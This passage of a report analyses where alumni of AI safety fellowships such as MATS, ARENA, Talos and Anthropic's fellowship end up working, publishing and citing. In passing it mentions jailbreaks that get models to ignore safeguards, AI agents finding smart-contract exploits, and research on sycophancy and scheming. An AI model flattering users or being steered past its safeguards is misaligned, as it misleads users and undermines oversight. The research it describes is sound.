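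ERA also lists alumni's employers but not their job titles. The missing titles matter most for GovAI, which hosts fellows for three months and research scholars for longer. It offers some scholars more permanent roles, as it did with three people in 2025. An alumnus "at GovAI" could therefore have a lasting job or another temporary research post.

### What the other programs report

ARENA documents its courses thoroughly, but it asks participants about their careers too early to show where they end up. On the last day of its eighth course, in June 2026, ARENA surveyed all 26 people who had completed it. Six had full-time AI safety jobs starting within four months, though all six had received their offers before the course began. Another six were in hiring processes, and two of them said this was a direct result of being at ARENA and the London office that hosts it. Eight were applying for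 jobs, five planned to apply later, and one was going into a neighbouring field that combines AI safety and biosecurity.

The seventh course, in January and February 2026, had similar results, but without the prior job offers. ARENA found that four of its 29 participants were in recruitment processes, one of them thanks to the course, and 24 were applying for jobs or planning to. Everyone answered these surveys, so they don't have the non-response problems of the MATS data. But planning to apply for a job isn't the same as getting one, so a follow-up six months later would be much more useful.

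According to Talos Network's *Support Talos AI Policy Placements*, 58 of the 83 people who finished its program between 2022 and 2025 (70%) moved into roles that contribute directly to advanced AI policy and safety. They work at the EU AI Office, the UK AI Security Institute, the OECD, national parliaments and think tanks such as RAND Europe and the Centre for European Policy Studies. The figure comes from a fundraising appeal, and Talos does not explain how it traced alumni or which roles it counted.

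The program's design makes some of this success more likely. David Conrad's *Talos Network needs your support in 2025* describes eight weeks of training and a week in Brussels, followed by a placement of four to six months at a think tank or another organisation working on AI policy. Many placements turn into full-time jobs. Talos pays for placements, so it matters whether the 58 include people still in them.

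Talos also shows how inaccurate estimates from LinkedIn can be. Clay found 62 Talos profiles, which may not all belong to the same 83 alumni. If they do, they cover three quarters of the alumni, but the share of profiles showing someone still in AI policy and safety could be anywhere from 60% to 94%, compared with a true rate of 70%. It would be 94% if all 58 people in the field had a profile that mentioned Talos, and 60% if all 21 people without such a profile were in the field.

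In recruiting for its winter 2027 program, LASR Labs says that 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security, the highest figure any program gives. Their employers include the UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research, the EU's AI office, Coefficient Giving and the OpenAI team that tests models for dangerous capabilities. Many others continued to work with their supervisors or are doing safety research for a PhD. LASR does not give the number of alumni or explain how it calculated the figure, so it is unclear whether the 90% includes the doctoral students.

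Pivotal had 129 alumni from seven cohorts by April 2026. Häberli and colleagues report that alumni went to organisations including the UK AI Security Institute, GovAI, SaferAI, IAPS, Timaeus and Google DeepMind, and to PhD programs at Oxford, Stanford, EPFL and Max Planck. A handful founded organisations, such as PRISM Evals and Catalyze Impact. Häberli and colleagues don't give the share of alumni at each destination, and one destination, Anthropic's fellowship, is another training program.

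GovAI had a record 74 fellows in 2025. Its director, Ben Garfinkel, writes in the annual report that alumni of its programs went on that year to Google DeepMind, the US Senate and the UK AI Security Institute, among other places. So not all of its alumni go to other nonprofits, but three examples are too few to show where they typically work.

IAPS published the background and next steps of all twelve fellows in its first cohort, which finished in October 2024. For such a small group, this is more informative than a percentage because readers can judge each case for themselves. For alumni in general, IAPS's *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027* lists employers including RAND, the Institute for Progress, the Future of Life Institute, the AI Futures Project and IAPS.

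SPAR, Principles of Intelligence and AI Safety Camp do not appear to publish current figures on where their alumni work. The gap is largest for SPAR, which offered more than 130 projects in spring 2026 and called that round the largest of any AI safety research fellowship so far. SPAR also has the most direct links to MATS of any program in Clay's data.

| Program | Date | People covered | Method | Destinations |
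|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARENA | June 2026 | All 26 who completed the course | Survey on the last day | 6 had safety jobs from before the course; 19 were seeking one or planned to; 1 in a neighbouring field |
| Talos Network | Late 2025 | 83 alumni | Not stated | 58 in AI policy and safety, at EU and national bodies, the OECD and think tanks |
| LASR Labs | 2026 | Number not stated | Not stated | 90% in AI safety or security, at government institutes, nonprofits and OpenAI |
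| IAPS | 2024 cohort | All 12 fellows | A profile of each fellow | Think tanks, government and industry (alumni in general) |
| Häberli and colleagues on Pivotal | April 2026 | 129 alumni | Examples | Government, nonprofits, Google DeepMind and PhDs |
| GovAI | 2025 | 74 fellows that year | Examples from the director | Google DeepMind, US Senate, UK AI Security Institute |
| ERA | Undated | 27 of over 200 fellows | Chosen by ERA | 16 of the 27 at community organisations, none at frontier labs |
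| SPAR, Principles of Intelligence, AI Safety Camp | – | – | – | No current figures |

### Why the figures differ

Some of the differences follow from the programs' goals. Talos concentrates on European policy, so its alumni go to Brussels think tanks and the EU AI Office. LASR expects its participants to join technical teams within a year, and its alumni go to places that hire for technical research. Only one of the 21 Tarbell fellows in Clay's sample had done another AI safety fellowship, probably because Tarbell prepares people for journalism and the other programs offer little that a reporter needs. Career stage also matters. BlueDot, whose courses are open to beginners, found that 37% of one group of 342 alumni were working roughly full time on AI safety. It would be unfair to compare that figure with results from a program that picks 3% of its applicants and trains them full time.

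Experienced fellows may return to the employer they had before the program. IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows* lists 28 people, including ten senior fellows, many with careers in government or the military. One works on national security policy at the UK AI Security Institute, and another has spent a decade in the British Foreign Office. If the first goes back to the institute, IAPS could truthfully name it as an employer of its alumni, even though the fellowship would not have placed anyone there. At least three other fellows had already been through programs such as MATS, which could also count them as alumni.

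The gap between LASR's 90% and Talos's 70% could be mostly due to differences in how they count. LASR includes security work and describes what alumni "have gone on to" do, which could cover someone who took a safety job and later left it, while Clay and MATS report what people are doing now. Talos requires a role to contribute "directly" to advanced AI policy and safety, and policy jobs are often hard to classify, since an official may spend one day a week on AI and the rest on telecoms. If ten of the 25 people Talos left out were borderline cases, counting them would raise its rate from 70% to 82%.

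## How many alumni join frontier AI companies, and what do they do there?

None of the nonprofit programs has published a reliable figure for how many of its alumni work at frontier labs. The clearest figure is from Anthropic, which reports that over 35% of past participants in its own fellowship have joined the company to work full time on AI safety. Most alumni who join labs probably do safety work, but estimates of the share of alumni in capabilities work range from about 1% to 11%.

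### From a fellowship to a lab

Mentors are the most direct link between a fellowship and a lab. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that MATS mentors include Ethan Perez and Sam Marks at Anthropic and several researchers at Google DeepMind. In a 2024 forum discussion, he described MATS as a pipeline that lets senior researchers on safety teams hire people after working with them for up to six and a half months.

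Employers put great weight on this kind of experience. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders at labs, nonprofits, think tanks and government bodies. When judging candidates, they relied more on having worked with them, or on a strong endorsement from a trusted colleague, than on credentials, interviews or publications. MATS attributes this to a shortage of senior researchers, which leaves employers with few people to supervise newcomers and makes a bad hire a serious problem. MATS has an interest in this conclusion, since it raises money from donors partly by arguing that its fellowships produce such references. But alumni give a similar account. In the 2025 survey, 21 respondents told MATS that a mentor's reference had helped them and 24 mentioned professional connections, though the most common answer, with 32, was better research or technical skills.

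A joint project also gives the fellow a paper that people at the lab already know. In one case, researchers tested whether AI agents could find flaws in smart contracts (programs that hold and move money on a blockchain), and the agents found exploits worth $4.6 million. Kidd describes the paper as MATS work done with an Anthropic team, while Anthropic lists it among its own fellows' projects. Both can be true, but anyone adding up the programs' achievements would count the paper twice.

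Even with good contacts, many alumni don't get a job straight away. MATS took its spring 2024 extension cohort to Google DeepMind's London offices, but about five months after the program, a third of those who replied were doing independent research. Labs probably have more openings now. Kidd said in January 2026 that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling every year. But such fast growth leaves little time for supervision. Kidd knew of one manager on that team with 18 direct reports, and said labs wanted people who could soon lead research or manage others.

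Labs are also more open to outsiders for safety research jobs than for implementation jobs. Research staff test new safety methods, while implementation staff have to build those methods into products without making a model worse at, say, coding or following instructions. According to the people MATS interviewed, labs mostly fill implementation jobs with engineers they already employ, because the work requires years of industry experience and can't be studied outside a frontier lab. Fellows are therefore more likely to get research jobs, especially if they specialise in a useful area such as evaluating language models.

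### The companies' own fellowships

Labs have begun to run fellowships themselves. Anthropic started with a pilot in March 2025, for which it planned to take 10 to 15 people for six months, mainly mid-career technical professionals who wanted to move into safety research. The fellowship now lasts four months, and more than 200 people have taken part. Anthropic reported that over 35% of the fellows who had finished had joined the company. That is about 70 people if nearly all had finished by then, and fewer if many were still fellows.

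When recruiting for its May and July 2026 cohorts, Anthropic gave a higher figure for a different measure, saying that over 40% of earlier fellows had "received a full-time offer". Some of them may have declined, and the figure covered more than one cohort, so it doesn't show that over 40% of the first cohort joined the company. If the first cohort was as small as Anthropic planned, 40% of it would have been only four to six people.

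Even 35% is a high rate, and the program's design helps explain it. Anthropic asks for applicants interested in working there full-time, and its own researchers supervise every project. It doesn't promise fellows a job, but it tells applicants that doing well may show they would be a good fit. The four-month fellowship is therefore partly a job interview. MATS fellows, by contrast, have mentors from dozens of organisations, so one would expect far fewer of them to join any single company.

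OpenAI's first Safety Fellowship is under way, so it has no placement record yet. OpenAI (2026) announced it in April as a pilot for external researchers, engineers and practitioners, running from September 14, 2026 to February 5, 2027. Fellows work with OpenAI mentors and must produce a substantial piece of work, such as a paper, benchmark or dataset. OpenAI welcomes social scientists and privacy specialists as well as computer scientists. The announcement does not mention jobs after the fellowship.

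| | MATS | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 12 weeks, often with an extension | 4 months | Nearly 5 months |
| Mentors' employers | Labs, nonprofits, government, universities | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Pay | $1,250 a week, plus housing (summer 2026 cohort) | $3,850 a week (mid-2026 cohorts) | A monthly stipend |
| Access to models | Depends on the project | Mainly open models and public interfaces | API credits, no access to internal systems |
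| Jobs at the host company | Not applicable | Over 35% of past fellows joined | None reported yet |

Anthropic and OpenAI both run their fellowships with help from Constellation, a community organisation in Berkeley. Constellation handles applications for Anthropic's fellowship and runs the Berkeley workspace that Anthropic's fellows use. OpenAI's fellows can also work at Constellation, and applicants to OpenAI's fellowship send questions to a Constellation address.

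### Why fellows want to work at labs

In the winter of 2023–24, before a career fair with 12 organisations, MATS asked its scholars which employers they would most like to meet. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI ranked highest. Only 23 scholars replied, fewer than half the cohort, and the employers they most wanted to meet may not be the ones they most wanted to work for. But scholars had given similar answers the previous summer, so the labs probably were popular.

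This result started an argument on LessWrong, where a commenter who worked in AI policy doubted that most scholars could do more good at labs than at government institutes, METR or new organisations. Labs are famous and pay well, so they can attract technical talent without a charity's help. The commenter also thought MATS had partly caused the preference for labs, because it chooses both the mentors and the fellows. ERA, for example, had decided to give two thirds of its places to governance and technical governance.

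Kidd replied that scholars mostly wanted to continue the research they had begun. In that cohort, 44% worked on interpretability and 17% on oversight or control, and labs had leading teams in both areas. Only 18% worked on evaluations, which METR and the government institutes specialize in. Kidd had also tried to recruit more governance mentors. MATS had approached 25 researchers for its next two programs, and seven had shown interest. Kidd thought some may have stayed away because of the program's links to the Berkeley community.

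Neel Nanda, who acknowledged that working at Google DeepMind biases him, defended the scholars' choice as long as they were joining safety teams. He argued that whichever company builds the most advanced AI should have an excellent alignment team, and that some research requires direct access to the best models. He added that junior researchers can learn more engineering at a lab than by starting an organisation, which is very hard to do without experience.

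The argument about access to stronger models is weaker for interpretability, which most of these scholars had chosen. Kidd said in 2026 that researchers outside the labs were doing excellent interpretability work on openly available models, which are now about as capable as the frontier models of a year or so earlier. Kidd thought access to stronger models mattered more for research on oversight and control. The argument about learning from experienced colleagues seems stronger, because employers want people who need little supervision.

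In reply to Kidd's explanation, the commenter also made the good point that people may choose interpretability *because* they want to work at a lab. Mentors' ratings give this some support. Mentors rated each scholar's commitment to reducing AI risk out of 10, where 5 meant that the scholar was partly motivated by it but might switch if it became too inconvenient. The median score was 8. However, 63% of the scholars who scored 5 or lower had a mentor at a lab, compared with 27% of those who scored higher. Kidd suggested that lab mentors might be stricter judges, or might really have had more scholars with weaker commitment, and thought both were probably true. A critic found the second explanation much more likely. Lab mentors still gave 78% of their scholars a 6 or higher.

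These preferences may have changed since 2024. By January 2026, evaluations had slightly overtaken interpretability at MATS, so more fellows were doing work that institutes and nonprofits also hire for.

### Safety teams and capabilities work

MATS initially reported that 7% of alumni in its 2024 survey did capabilities work, and listed five people. It later noticed that two of the five had not completed the program before winter 2023–24, which put them outside the survey's scope. Two of the other three had replied after MATS finalized its data, which left one respondent out of 72, or 1.4%.

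MATS noted that including the two late replies would give 3 out of 74, or 4.1%, but reasonably considered this misleading because the total left out other alumni who replied late. Still, 1.4% is very likely too low for all alumni, since two of the three known cases missed the cut-off.

The "capabilities" label also covers different kinds of work. According to *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, one of the three alumni was on Anthropic's pretraining team. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a language model, in which it learns from vast amounts of text, so this is capabilities work by any definition. Another did both "alignment and pretraining" at Anthropic. The third was at a start-up incubator, working on companies meant to improve AI safety, which many people would not call capabilities work.

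The survey asked about people's work, not their employers, so staff on labs' safety teams mostly appear under alignment. A low capabilities figure therefore doesn't mean that few alumni work at labs. People also change teams, and Kidd mentioned an alumnus who had joined a lab's capabilities team and moved to safety projects as soon as possible.

| When | Share in capabilities work | Basis |
|---|---|---|
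| Spring 2024 | 3.7% | Surveyed alumni, in a comment by Kidd |
| September 2024, first version | 7% | Five people, two of them outside the survey's scope |
| September 2024, corrected | 1.4% | 1 of 72 respondents |
| The same, with two late replies | 4.1% | 3 of 74 |
| 2026 | 11% | Kidd's ratio of 8 safety jobs to 1 capabilities job |

The last row comes from a forum discussion in which Kidd wrote that MATS's long-term career data showed eight alumni in safety roles for every one in capabilities. That puts 11% in capabilities, leaving out alumni who do neither kind of work. The ratio in the 2024 survey was much higher, at 56 to 1, or 35 to 1 without the independent researchers. Kidd did not give the counts behind the 8-to-1 ratio, but it may well be more accurate, because career data can include people who never answer surveys. More alumni may also have moved into capabilities work since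 2024, as labs have grown.

If the ratio is right, it is probably lower among alumni at labs, because the eight safety jobs include those at nonprofits, universities and government institutes, while most of the capabilities jobs are presumably at AI companies. For example, if a third of the safety jobs and all of the capabilities jobs are at labs, the ratio there is less than 3 to 1. Clay's LinkedIn study, which found 4.5% of fellows at labs without an explicit safety role, is at least compatible with this.

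### Do the programs speed up AI?

Some people in the community worry that fellowships do harm by training people who then help build more powerful AI. If such AI arrives sooner, there is less time to make it safe.

In 2023, MATS responded to this concern by arguing that most of its scholars would have worked in AI or machine learning anyway, because the typical scholar was already a graduate student in a technical subject. It also tried to discourage people mainly interested in an AI career by advertising mostly within the community, paying less than an industry internship and requiring some knowledge of AI safety. It estimated that one additional typical scholar working on safety was worth five to ten additional typical capabilities researchers. It reasoned that safety was the smaller field and had more easy problems left, while most capabilities researchers "do pointless stuff like image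 generation".

The first argument doesn't hold for everyone. One respondent to the 2024 survey probably would not have gone into technical research without MATS and was less than 70% sure that the change was for the better.

A commenter in the 2026 discussion illustrated the argument about size with invented numbers. In the example, there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, a ratio of 10 to 1. A program then trains 1,000 people, and half go into each field. This enlarges capabilities by 5% and safety by 50%, so the ratio falls to 7 to 1. The commenter thought it was very pessimistic to assume that half of MATS's scholars go into capabilities. With Kidd's ratio of 8 to 1, about 889 of the recruits would go into safety and 111 into capabilities, leaving about 5.4 capabilities researchers for every safety researcher.

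But a better ratio is only useful if more safety work gets done before dangerous AI arrives. Suppose the original 10,000 capabilities researchers would take ten years to build it. Then 10,500 would take about nine and a half. In that time, 1,500 safety researchers would do roughly 14,300 person-years of work, compared with 10,000 without the program. So the even split still helps, provided the recruits are average.

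Recruits to capabilities may speed up progress more than average researchers do, but for the gain to disappear, each would have to speed it up as much as ten of them. MATS believed in 2023 that many of the 10,000 do work that hardly affects the frontier. If that is true and the recruits join pretraining teams at leading labs, a tenfold difference is conceivable. It would also make an alumnus at Anthropic more important than a typical capabilities researcher. With an 8 to 1 split, each recruit to capabilities would have to count for about 80 average researchers, which is much harder to believe.

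In the 2026 discussion, Kidd valued safety recruits even more highly than MATS had in 2023, guessing that one new safety researcher would make up for about 100 new capabilities researchers, though 10 was also plausible. If the 8 to 1 ratio is correct, the guess matters little, because the programs would do more good than harm even if a capabilities researcher did several times as much harm as a safety researcher did good.

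All of this assumes that safety work makes AI safer on balance. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that "all safety work is capabilities work", and discussed the best-known example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. Safety researchers developed the method to steer models, but it also made them far more useful, which helped start the ChatGPT boom and drew money into the field. Kidd was undecided about whether this had sped up AI unnecessarily. He thought that someone else would soon have developed the method, and that the safety field was then too small to make much use of a delay.

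The work of Anthropic's fellows raises the same issue. One fellow developed a method that can block whole classes of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards, after being shown only a few examples. Anthropic calls this method a key component of its safeguards for models deployed at its third safety level, where it takes stricter precautions against misuse. The research protects the public from misuse of these models, but it also gives Anthropic less reason to hold them back.

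The argument about size can still hold if safety work also advances capabilities. Even if every safety researcher advanced capabilities as much as a capabilities researcher does, the even split in the example would still produce over a third more safety work before dangerous AI arrived. The argument would fail if safety work were useful for today's products but useless for the systems people are most worried about. A commenter in the 2026 discussion feared that methods that keep current models in line might speed up progress without leading to methods that work on much more capable ones. Kidd is more hopeful, partly because today's models can already help with safety research. Kidd also argues that companies are more willing to adopt cheaper safety methods, which also give regulators something practical to require.

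Other participants in that discussion debated earlier efforts to interest people in AI risk, which contributed to the creation of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. One thought that counting this contribution would make those efforts harmful overall. Another replied that one would then have to count the whole movement concerned with AI risk as a benefit too. This history is a poor guide to the effect of today's fellowships, because labs now have plenty of money and applicants from elsewhere.

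### Have alumni on lab safety teams left the community?

A lab safety team can seem like an extension of the community. Evan Hubinger was the only mentor in the first MATS program and later led a team at Anthropic that recruited a MATS alumnus. Perez, Marks and Kyle Fish, who studies the possible welfare of AI systems at Anthropic, have mentored for MATS and are on Anthropic's list of potential mentors for its own fellows. An alumnus can therefore go from MATS to Anthropic and keep the same supervisor, research topic and circle of colleagues. When trusted references matter this much in hiring, a researcher nobody in the network knows is at a disadvantage.

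A lab is still a very different employer. It earns its money from customers and investors, so its safety staff don't depend on Coefficient Giving for their salaries. They can work on models that millions of people use, alongside engineers from the software industry who have never done a fellowship. They also have to consider commercial pressure. Kidd has acknowledged concerns that well-meaning young researchers might change their values at a lab or find it hard to raise the alarm, and in 2024 MATS planned a workshop on safety culture at labs. One commenter doubted that lab researchers could judge fairly whether their work was beneficial, since their jobs depend on not believing it is harmful.

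Alumni who join a former mentor's team often work with the same people as before, but for a new employer and on that employer's products. Those who go into pretraining or product engineering move further from the alignment community, and few people in it would count that as a success.

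## How many alumni enter universities, and does their research reach other academics?

No program has published a count of its alumni at universities. The best available figure is from the spring 2024 MATS extension, where four of the 18 people who replied (22%) were working on a PhD about five months later. Much more data exists on what alumni publish. Many of their papers appear at mainstream machine-learning conferences, but it is unclear how many of the people who cite them work outside AI safety.

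### Returning, starting and leaving

Many MATS fellows come from universities. According to Kidd, 12 of the 90 scholars in summer 2024 had finished a PhD and 11 were working on one. He says MATS tries to attract top computer science PhD students. The previous winter, nearly half the scholars were students. An alumnus at a university may therefore have returned to a degree they started before MATS rather than found a new position.

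MATS does not separate new doctoral students from returning ones, so even the two extension scholars whose PhD plans worked out could each have been new or returning. Half of the 36 scholars did not reply, so the share of the whole group in PhD programs could be from 11% to 61%.

Students who return may bring a new research topic, as the survey respondent at Imperial hoped to do with an idea from MATS. But their supervisor has to agree, and some supervisors dislike the interruption. Another respondent told MATS that leaving temporarily to do something "completely unrelated to my phd" had slightly affected their relationship with their supervisor.

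Johannes Treutlein attended MATS in summer 2022, wrote a paper with Evan Hubinger, and then began a PhD at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a safety research group at UC Berkeley. According to MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, alumni have also joined Mila, a large machine-learning institute in Montreal, and groups at New York University and Northeastern University. MATS lists these four academic groups last, after 24 other employers, and gives no numbers for any of them. A student who joins CHAI stays mostly among safety researchers, whereas most people at Mila presumably work on something else.

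Treutlein was a doctoral student in 2023 but left academia and has worked at Anthropic since 2024, so the date of a survey affects whether it counts someone as an academic. Others leave before finishing a PhD, like the respondent who paused one to join Anthropic, or afterwards, like Marius Hobbhahn, who has a PhD in machine learning and runs Apollo Research. MATS has not published the number of alumni who left academia. About 14 of the 72 respondents to the 2024 survey held a PhD, but the results do not show how many of them still worked at a university.

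The other programs' records are thinner still, and none of them gives a count of alumni doing PhDs.

### What alumni publish

Publications are a second measure of integration, because people outside universities can still write for academics. In the 2024 survey, 68% of respondents had published alignment research during or since MATS. LessWrong posts were the most common form (45%), though some respondents had written conference and journal papers. LessWrong posts are not peer reviewed, and most of their readers already follow the community's debates. At least one respondent wanted to do more than "get some LW upvotes" and see the result forgotten.

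Scholars in the spring 2024 extension aimed more at academic readers. Machine learning researchers mostly publish reviewed work at conferences rather than in journals, and the deadlines for NeurIPS, one of the largest conferences, and for an interpretability workshop at ICML both fell in May, in the middle of the extension. About 75% of the scholars published a paper, a blog post or code. MATS reports in its summary that conferences accepted 57% of the published results, which would be about 43% of scholars if each had one result, but later reports that around 57% of the whole cohort published a peer-reviewed paper. So roughly half of the scholars passed peer review, though workshops usually have a lower bar than the main conference.

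MATS also keeps its own record of alumni papers, which doesn't depend on who answers a survey. MATS's unsigned analysis *Do application features predict post-program publications?* groups people by the last program they attended.

| Last program attended | People | With a publication | Median papers | Mean citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023–24 | 26 | 14 (54%) | 1 | 41.7 |
| Spring 2024 extension | 25 | 19 (76%) | 1 | 45.9 |
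| Summer 2024 | 42 | 26 (62%) | 1 | 33.0 |
| Extension after summer 2024 | 33 | 31 (94%) | 3 | 37.8 |
| Winter 2024–25 | 27 | 19 (70%) | 2 | 10.3 |
| Extension after winter 2024–25 | 46 | 37 (80%) | 2 | 18.9 |
| Summer 2025 | 21 | 10 (48%) | 0 | 0.9 |
| Extension after summer 2025 | 75 | 47 (63%) | 1 | 8.3 |
| Early 2026 | 87 | 12 (14%) | 0 | 2.2 |

Of the 199 people in the first six rows, 146 (73%) had published at least once. The rate was 84% for those whose last program was an extension and 62% for those who stopped after the main program. Extension fellows had more funded time to finish a paper, but they also needed a mentor's endorsement, so they were probably already stronger researchers. The newest cohorts have low figures mostly because papers take a long time to write and get through review.

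Some of this output comes from people who already knew how to publish. For the summer 2025 and early 2026 cohorts, the best single predictor of publishing after MATS was the score reviewers gave the applicant's earlier publication record.

In the 2025 alumni survey, about 29 of the 73 respondents whose last program came before summer 2025 (40%) reported a paper at a top-tier conference. The true rate for all alumni is probably lower, given who chose to reply, although the share with any publication (77%) is close to the share in MATS's own record.

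A few of these papers have impressed people outside AI safety. Nina Panickssery, who attended in summer 2023, published a method for steering a language model by changing its internal activations. The paper won an Outstanding Paper Award at the 2024 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, where most researchers work on language technology in general.

### What citation totals leave out

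MATS's paper and citation counts have grown quickly. When it recruited for its ninth cohort in 2025, MATS counted more than 115 papers on the preprint server arXiv and more than 5,200 citations. When it recruited for summer 2026, it had more than 150 papers, 7,400 citations and an h-index of 37. The latest totals are more than 220 papers and 19,000 citations, with an h-index of 59.

The h-index is the largest number *h* such that *h* papers have at least *h* citations each. MATS's h-index of 59 means that 59 of its papers have at least 59 citations each, and the other 160 or so have at most 59. The physicist Jorge Hirsch devised the index to compare individual scientists. It is less informative for an organisation, because it never falls and tends to rise as more people join. MATS has had far more participants than any university research group has members.

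The totals also include papers on which fellows were a small part of the team. MATS features a 2023 paper on sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell users what they want to hear. MATS lists only one of its 19 authors, Meg Tong, as a fellow. Tong may have done much of the work, but some readers probably found the paper through better-known co-authors.

A citation total doesn't show who is citing, which is the main problem with using it to judge whether alumni research reaches other academics. The counts come from a Google Scholar profile that MATS linked to in an advertisement on a mailing list for academic linguists. Google Scholar includes citations from preprints and theses as well as reviewed papers. A citation from one MATS fellow to another adds as much to the total as a citation from a professor with no connection to AI safety. To separate them, someone would have to look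 up who wrote the citing papers, though a random sample of a few hundred would be enough for a good estimate.

Papers can have many citations and still circulate within a small group. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) finds that papers funded by large technology companies have more citations than other AI papers but are more insular. Insularity is therefore not unique to AI safety, and MATS papers with co-authors at labs might be insular too.

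### Do safety researchers work with other academics?

The most detailed study of collaboration, *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025), compares AI safety with AI ethics, a neighbouring field that concentrates on present harms such as discrimination. Roytburg and Miller searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to remove irrelevant papers. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. A paper counted as pure safety if all its matching keywords came from the safety list, pure ethics if they all came from the ethics list, and mixed otherwise. Authors received the same labels based on their papers.

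Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. Safety authors worked with each other 73.5% of the time, and ethics authors did so 68.2% of the time. The overall figure is higher than either, probably because it leaves out collaborations with mixed authors. Mixed authors made up 51% of the people in this network, so the 83.1% figure understates how much the two fields overlap.

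Roytburg and Miller also argue that the links between the fields are fragile. They found that the best-connected 1% of authors were on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. But the figure was still 52.9% when they assigned the safety and ethics labels at random, so most of the concentration comes from the shape of the network, in which a few prolific people connect everyone else. The distances between researchers are better evidence of separation. Only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% under random labels.

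The study's method also produces some of the 83.1%. A paper's keywords help determine the label of everyone who wrote it, so coauthors tend to get the same label. Suppose a MATS alumnus writes two interpretability papers with a professor who otherwise works on computer vision. The professor's vision papers contain no safety or ethics keywords, so they drop out of the data. Both people then count as pure safety authors, and their collaboration counts as one within a single field. The study therefore can't show whether safety researchers are isolated from the rest of computer science.

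This data covers authors and papers but not fellowships, so it does not show which authors are program alumni. Anyone with a list of alumni could match it against the author names, and MATS already has such a list for its publication record. The sample would still leave out alumni who publish only on LessWrong or as preprints, and they may be the most detached from academia.

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences by title and abstract. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, when they overtook ethics papers. Well-known machine-learning conferences now accept more than a thousand safety papers a year.

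The three ethics conferences published 63 of the 2,182 safety papers, or 2.9%. Silva treats this low number as a sign of separation, but the conferences are small and published only 2.5% of all papers in the sample, so safety papers appeared there about as often as one would expect.

The papers' content is better evidence of a gap. Only 11% of safety papers mentioned harm to people or social groups in the abstract, compared with 78% of ethics papers, and about 1% included studies of people. Part of this difference comes from Silva's definitions, which usually put research on social bias under ethics. Silva's definition of safety is also narrower than Roytburg and Miller's, which includes more work on robustness and explainability.

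The AI safety community's share of the growth is also uncertain. Interpretability, alignment training and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) made up 72% of Silva's safety papers. Control, scheming, dangerous capabilities and biological risk, which are some of the community's most characteristic concerns, together accounted for just 28 papers in six years. Perhaps this research was too new to have reached conferences by 2025, or researchers published it elsewhere. But many of the 2,182 papers probably came from academics who had never taken part in a fellowship.

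### Why alumni choose or avoid universities

Money is one reason to avoid academia. Kidd said that a Stanford PhD pays less than MATS, which pays less than a Google internship. Doctoral students without a computing budget like a MATS fellow's also have to use smaller models or choose more theoretical topics.

Some scholars in the 2024 extension hesitated to commit three or four years to a PhD, which is understandable if they expect very powerful AI soon. In a rough calculation of how fast the field should grow, Kidd assumed that researchers would have about three years to align advanced AI with the help of earlier systems. One commenter found the calculation too speculative to be informative, but someone who believed it might not want to spend those years on a degree. Short timelines are a good reason to avoid a program with heavy coursework or a supervisor who insists on another topic, but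 a weaker reason to avoid universities altogether, because doctoral students also do research.

A degree may also help less than expected in getting an AI safety job. The employers MATS interviewed in late 2025 relied on references from people they trusted and gave little weight to ordinary academic references, because "every professor says their students are brilliant". A student whose supervisor is unknown in the AI safety community could therefore finish a PhD with a less useful reference than a MATS fellow gets in three months.

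The same interviews contain arguments for a PhD. Employers expected AI to take over more junior technical work within two to five years, so they would need fewer people for it and more people who can judge which research is worth doing. They also found that three-month projects were often too short to show who could work without close supervision. A doctorate gives students years to show that they can, usually with steadier funding than the grants that support independent researchers. In the 2024 extension, most scholars who were considering independent research worried about its stability.

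Academics are also more independent of the organisations that dominate the field. A university lecturer's salary normally doesn't depend on a frontier lab or Coefficient Giving, even if some research grants do. Academic review brings in critics who don't share the community's assumptions. The field may need more outside scrutiny. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes a pilot in which none of ten papers cited an independent replication, outside audit or external red-team study of its central claim. This is weak evidence, because a new paper can hardly cite a replication of its own result. The full study will cover at least 30 papers.

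Alumni can also interest other academics in alignment. After MATS, Jesse Hoogland helped organise a conference on alignment and singular learning theory, a branch of mathematical statistics that Hoogland's group, Timaeus, applies to neural networks. One respondent to the 2024 survey had interested more people at their university in alignment research, and said their advisor would teach a course on AI safety the following semester. Such a course can reach students who would never have applied to a fellowship. It is the only such course mentioned in the replies MATS published, but those were just a selection, so there may well be others.

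## How many alumni go into government?

No program has published a count of its alumni in government. Partial records suggest that government employs only a minority of alumni, even among those who trained for policy work, and that more work at think tanks that advise governments. Programs usually report the two groups together, which makes the number entering government look larger than it is.

### Public bodies and think tanks

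The main public employers are the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), national legislatures and the EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission responsible for the most capable AI models. CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it in 2025 and moved its focus from safety towards innovation, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. Staff at think tanks such as RAND and GovAI write research and advice for bodies like these but have no official powers.

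The share of alumni in government depends heavily on which employers count as government. Of the 27 alumni ERA chose to name, four (15%) were at government institutes. Including those at RAND and the Center for Strategic and International Studies brings the total to seven (26%), and adding those at GovAI, IAPS and the Institute for Law & AI brings it to 14 (52%).

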